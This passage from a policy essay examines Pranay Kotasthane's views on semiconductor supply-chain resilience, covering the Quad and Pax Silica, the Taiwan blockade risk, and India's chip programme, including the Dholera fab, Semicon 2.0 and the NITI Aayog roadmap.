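Kotasthane acknowledged that the Quad's members lacked leading-edge fabs. He wanted the group to bring in Taiwan and South Korea later, as part of a widening "bubble of trust", a phrase he took from his colleague Nitin Pai. Waiting for them would make economic sense, he wrote, but they might hedge, while the Quad already had a clear motive to compete with China. This was a reasonable way to start, but it meant that the first version of the partnership could do little about the shortage that a Taiwan crisis would cause at the newest nodes.

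In September 2021 the Quad's leaders launched an initiative to map chip capacity and find weaknesses in the supply chain. In *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move*, Kotasthane welcomed it as a shift away from national self-sufficiency, but said much more was needed. He suggested a jointly held Supply Chain Resilience Fund. While the United States concentrated on the leading edge, the fund could support analogue and memory fabs at 45 nanometres and above in India, Japan or Australia. He warned that this would work only if Washington relaxed its restrictions on sharing technology.

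By December 2025 he expected much less of the Quad. He told the Mizuho India Japan Study Centre webinar that it mainly made it easier for two or three members to cooperate, such as India and Japan, which had formed a chip supply chain partnership in 2023. He thought the Quad was unlikely to carry out large chip projects itself, especially after shifts in US policy. Eri Ikeda broadly agreed, and added that competition within the industry makes big joint projects difficult.

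Kotasthane had foreseen part of this. His 2021 paper names the pursuit of national self-sufficiency as the first obstacle to a partnership, and the United States as the member most likely to find it attractive. His proposed fabs have also become harder to make profitable. He told the webinar that he expects a glut at mature nodes, so new fabs will need "anchor customers", large buyers who commit to regular orders. A fund that built fabs without securing these customers could lose a lot of public money.

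### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a more recent attempt at the same kind of cooperation. India signed the US-led declaration in February 2026, on the last day of the India AI Impact Summit (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). DNN24's *Pax Silica* (2026) reprints an article Kotasthane wrote about it for SPAN, the US Embassy's magazine. He says its members would, in principle, form a "trusted zone" in which minerals, chip designs, manufacturing capacity, AI models and data move fairly freely. Each member would specialise in some stages, and together they would cover enough of the supply chain that no outsider could coerce them by cutting off one part.

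Kotasthane acknowledges that buying from trusted partners will sometimes cost more than buying from the cheapest supplier, and that members would accept lower efficiency in exchange for resilience. This is close to his 2021 goal of redundancy, but covers a wider range of technologies.

All of this describes Pax Silica's aims, and the SPAN article gives no example of a fab, mineral contract or shared reserve that exists because of it. An embassy magazine is an unlikely place for criticism of an American initiative, and Kotasthane is an alumnus of a State Department programme.

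He is more critical of Washington in the interview with Pranav Agarwal, where he says that the United States is alienating its allies and has abandoned many of its commitments. He doesn't apply this to Pax Silica, but it is an obvious problem for a zone that depends on trust in the United States. In *'Sits uneasily with Trump's America First agenda'*, Agarwal (2026) reports that Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic analyst, does make the connection and doubts that Pax Silica can do well after the Quad failed. In *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, Desai (2026) sees joining as a calculated step towards advanced technology, but wants India to keep its freedom of action.

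### Could partners replace Taiwan's output in a crisis?

A blockade would stop Taiwan's exports whether or not the island belonged to Pax Silica. For several years, plants elsewhere could replace only a small part of the lost supply. They make about 10% of leading-edge chips, so they would have to produce five times as much to restore even half of the normal supply.

New fabs would open too late to help in a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. TSMC had begun building its second Arizona fab by December 2022 and completed the structure in 2025, but volume production will not start until the second half of 2027. That is about five years in peacetime for the world's most experienced foundry. Kotasthane expects a blockade or invasion to cause shortages for at least two to three years, so a fab started on the first day might open after the worst was over.

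Packaging also limits what diversification can achieve. GeekRadar reports that TSMC began early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona only this year. Until that plant opens, AI processors made at the Phoenix fab will need advanced packaging elsewhere.

Kotasthane told Agarwal that China's leverage from rare earths would shrink once other places had 30–40% of capacity and substitutes had reduced demand. Advanced chips have almost no substitutes, so the share of capacity needed outside Taiwan is probably higher, and the current share is far below 30%.

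A small alternative supply would still be valuable if it went to the most urgent uses, such as hospital equipment or telephone networks, but someone would have to decide which uses those were. In 2021, Kotasthane proposed giving Quad companies preferential access to fabs that their governments had helped to fund, but the Phoenix fabs belong to TSMC.

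## What does Kotasthane think India should do?

Kotasthane wants India to have a strong presence at several stages of the chip supply chain, which he thinks would give it strategic leverage. He proposed this in April 2025 as an alternative to self-reliance, which he considers impossible for any country. He didn't explain how the leverage would work. Presumably other countries would hesitate to cut off India's chips if their own companies needed something from India in return. India would have to be very good at a few things that others can't easily replace, which is cheaper and more realistic than making everything.

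Chip design is the obvious area for India to focus on. About 20% of the world's chip designers work in India, but mostly for foreign companies, and Indian firms design very few products of their own. Kotasthane told a Mizuho India Japan Study Centre webinar in December 2025 that the 25 largest fabless companies all have design centres in the country. He said global figures understate India's contribution because they count the work under the country where a company has its headquarters.

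Design gives India less leverage than these numbers suggest. The foreign companies own the designs and could move some of the work elsewhere if India tried to exploit its position. Losing their Indian engineers would delay future products but wouldn't stop production of existing chips, whereas closing a fab would stop supply within weeks.

India is much weaker at the other stages. It has some fabrication facilities for strategic and defence needs but no commercial production at scale. Its packaging industry is small but growing.

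### A plan for working with Taiwan

In the Takshashila Institution's *Complement to Succeed*, a draft article for a Taiwanese policy report, Kotasthane and Arjun Gargeyas proposed that India partner with Taiwan. They wrote it after the Quad launched its chip initiative in September 2021. They argue that Taiwan has the foundries and packaging companies India lacks, and that India has design engineers whom Taiwanese firms could use.

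They suggest joint research centres where universities and companies from both countries would work on chip architectures, technical standards and new semiconductor materials. To help design companies work together, the two governments would issue visas faster, make it easier to employ each other's citizens and relax restrictions on capital flows, so that firms could license technology more freely. India would also lower import duties on chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan would join the Quad's initiative, as Kotasthane had suggested in his working paper.

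According to the article, assembly and testing hold more promise than fabrication. Relatively low-skilled workers are easier to find in India, so Taiwanese firms such as ASE and Powertech could gain by moving some of their packaging there.

India has indeed moved faster here. The Indian company CG Semi opened an $870 million packaging plant in Gujarat in July 2026, with an initial capacity of 200 million chips a year (Stan, 2026, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*). Of the 12 chip projects the government had approved by August, three were in commercial production, and the minister expected five to be running by the end of the year (The Tribune, *Five semiconductor plants to be operational by end of 2026, says Vaishnaw*).

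### Why start with older nodes?

Kotasthane and Gargeyas recommend specialised analogue fabs at older nodes such as 65 nanometres. Analogue chips handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage, and they gain much less from smaller transistors than processors do. Older nodes also reduce the economic risk of failure, according to the Takshashila Institution article. It gives no reasons, but such a fab needs no extreme ultraviolet machines and avoids the constant reinvestment required at the leading edge.

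Older technology is also easier to obtain. Kotasthane said that American and Taiwanese chip laws protect the most advanced technologies, and that India "isn't exactly a threat to the likes of TSMC or Intel" (Takshashila Institution, *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in ThePrint on India's semiconductor ambitions*).

A fab of this kind couldn't replace TSMC's leading-edge output in a crisis. It would lack the machines and the process to make the newest chips, and an AI processor redesigned for 65 nanometres would need many times as much silicon and far more electricity. The fab could still help makers of cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

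### The fab at Dholera

Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial fab at Dholera in Gujarat, with technology from PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. The company plans to make 50,000 wafers a month at nodes from 28 to 110 nanometres, according to its *Semiconductor Foundry*. That would equal about 3.5% of TSMC's total capacity in 2025. Kotasthane described the fab as a 28-nanometre plant that could prepare the way for 14- and 12-nanometre production.

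Kotasthane's estimate of at least four years to production was more cautious than the official forecast. At the ground-breaking in March 2024, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised the first chip for December 2026, according to The Pioneer's *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026* (2024). By July 2026 Vaishnaw expected commercial production in mid-2028. Kotasthane's four-year minimum ends in March 2028 if counted from the ground-breaking, or in spring 2029 if counted from his article. Both dates are closer to the minister's revised forecast than December 2026 is.

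The first chips will also be less advanced than many people expected. Production will at first rely mainly on the 90-nanometre process, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026). Tata replied it had always planned to start with 55 and 90 nanometres, and PSMC said technology transfers usually begin with mature nodes. But the Tata group's chairman had called 28 nanometres the starting point of its chip business, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to Start India's First Chip Fab With 90nm Technology*. Starting with an easier process is sensible for a company that has never run a fab, although the chips will probably earn less.

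Kotasthane warned that many of the first chips would be defective, which would raise costs. Suppose processing a wafer of 1,000 chips costs $2,000. If 90% of them work, each good chip costs about $2.22. If only half work, each costs $4. A new fab can't charge more than an experienced rival for the same part. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why he thinks the fab's success depends on how quickly it improves its yield.

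The risk of failure is smaller at an older node than at the leading edge, but it is not small. The planned investment in the Dholera fab is $10.7 billion, many times the typical cost that Harit and Budania give for a fab at 28 to 65 nanometres, though the fab's size probably accounts for much of the difference. The central government agreed to pay up to half, so taxpayers would share a large loss if the fab failed.

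Tata's Dholera fab was in an advanced stage of construction in December 2026, and the company's leadership said it was on track, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). Vaishnaw expects the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). ASML has agreed to provide technology, and Fujifilm plans to invest about ₹7 billion in a materials plant nearby.

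Tata has made less progress in finding the anchor customers Kotasthane considers necessary. Webindia123 reports that Tata and the chipmaker Nexperia are preparing to make Nexperia's MOSFETs, simple electronic switches, at Dholera. L&T Semiconductor, an Indian chip designer, is exploring production there. Neither announcement gives an order size.

The project also remains dependent on Taiwan. A blockade in 2027 or 2028 could cut Tata off from PSMC's help before Tata's engineers had mastered the process, and delay the fab just when India most needed it.

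### What is new in India's programme?

Kotasthane told the Mizuho India Japan Study Centre webinar that India's current attempt to build a chip industry differs from earlier ones in four ways. The government pays part of the capital cost upfront, and the states add incentives of their own. The programme covers the whole chain from design to packaging, and the government now recognises that chips matter geopolitically.

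He was less confident about the market and the workforce. The glut he expects at mature nodes could push down prices just as Dholera opens. He also called the shortage of manufacturing talent "perhaps the biggest bottleneck today". Most of India's engineers know software or design rather than production. India aims to train about 85,000 engineers, but in chip design, where it is already strong. The equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research are helping with manufacturing training, and India is trying to attract engineers of Indian origin who have worked in fabs abroad.

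In July 2026, the government approved ₹1,275 billion for a second phase, Semicon 2.0, up from ₹760 billion for the first, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Kotasthane (2026) writes in *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* that the government will cover a smaller share of each new project's cost than in the first phase, but will support more kinds of work.

| Type of support | Semicon 1.0 | Semicon 2.0 |
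|---|---|---|
| Silicon fabs | 50% of capital cost | 40% |
| Advanced packaging | 50% of capital cost | 35% |
| Older types of packaging | 50% of capital cost | 25% |
| Sales of chips by Indian designers | 4–6% of net sales | 9% |
| Research and training | No separate funding | Up to 75% of project cost |

Kotasthane thinks the second phase of the scheme is more coherent than the first, and he particularly likes its funding for talent, research and shared design tools. The first phase aimed to support 100 design start-ups but reached only 24. The second offers design start-ups up to ₹150 million each in seed funding, and the government can also buy shares in them.

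He worries about the government holding shares in start-ups. Venture investors expect most start-ups to fail, but Indian auditors may treat a loss of public money as possible misconduct, so officials will probably be too cautious. For chips with strategic uses, the state computing centre C-DAC will co-own the intellectual property, which he thinks will put off private investors. He had also wanted the government to fund any company registered in India, whoever owned it. The scheme drops the fixed limit on foreign investment, but Indian citizens, or in some cases people of Indian origin with overseas citizenship, must still own and control the company.

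A single agency, the India Semiconductor Mission, must now run ten categories of support, manage shareholdings and collect royalties. Kotasthane thinks the scheme's success depends above all on whether the agency has the administrative capacity to do this.

### Tariffs and local sales

Kotasthane opposes two policies that might seem to protect a young industry: high tariffs on imported materials and India's exclusion from ITA-3, an extension of the World Trade Organization's agreement to remove tariffs on information technology. Indian packaging plants must import their wafers, so a tariff raises their costs while foreign competitors buy the same wafers more cheaply. In another invented example, a plant imports $90 worth of wafers and charges $10 to package the chips. A 10% tariff would cost it $9, almost everything it earns for the work.

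The other policy would restrict Indian-made chips to the Indian market. He thinks this would stifle innovation and prevent companies from expanding abroad. It would especially hurt a large fab, which has to keep its machines running to cover its fixed costs and may not find enough buyers in one country.

Kotasthane's support for free trade has limits. He calls Semicon 2.0's support for chipmaking machines and materials arguably its most critical addition, and he approves of paying manufacturers a bonus for using Indian components. The bonus is easier to defend than a tariff because it doesn't make imports more expensive, but it could still encourage manufacturers to choose worse local parts.

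### How the government's roadmap differs

Kotasthane's strategy overlaps with *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The roadmap also recommends starting with mature nodes, packaging and design, and sets a target of making India "indispensable" to the global industry by 2035. But its long-term goals still include making every chip at home, which Kotasthane rejects.

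The roadmap stresses imports much more, which meet 90–95% of India's chip demand. It warns that imports could cost $240 billion a year by 2035 if they keep growing at the recent rate. That is more than the roadmap's own forecast of about $206 billion for India's total chip demand that year, so the warning is exaggerated.

NITI Aayog wants domestic production to meet 15–25% of local demand by 2030 and 35–50% by 2035. The first target looks out of reach if it refers to value. At full capacity, Dholera would process 600,000 wafers a year. If each sold for $3,000, the total would be $1.8 billion, or about 2% of the $87 billion of demand that the roadmap forecasts for 2030. The target would be easier to meet if it referred to the number of chips, because cheap chips would count as much as expensive ones.

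### Diplomatic and military choices

Even a successful chip programme would leave India with difficult decisions in a Taiwan crisis. Vijay Gokhale, a former head of India's foreign service, discusses these in detail in *What Should India Do Before the Next Taiwan Strait Crisis?* (2023). He recommends that the National Security Council Secretariat lead a government-wide assessment of the likely damage. India would then prepare contingency plans and agree on the warning signs that should trigger them.

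Gokhale also wants India to work out in advance what the United States and China would expect of it. Washington might ask for logistical help, possibly including use of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands. Beijing might build up forces along the disputed border, or even launch a limited strike, to deter India from helping. He thinks India can no longer mediate, as it tried to in the 1950s, because China sees it as leaning towards the United States. He wants India instead to keep voicing concern about destabilising behaviour and to consult its partners before a crisis. He evidently thinks little of this has happened. In a 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, Ved Shinde quotes him as saying, "We are totally unprepared for a crisis in the Taiwan Strait."

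Kotasthane's proposals for India are mainly about industry and trade. Bringing Taiwan into the Quad's chip initiative would be a diplomatic step, but he and Gargeyas don't discuss China's possible reaction in their article. He supports closer ties with Taiwan's chip companies, but he doesn't say in these proposals whether India should join sanctions against China, let American forces use its territory or give Taiwan military help.
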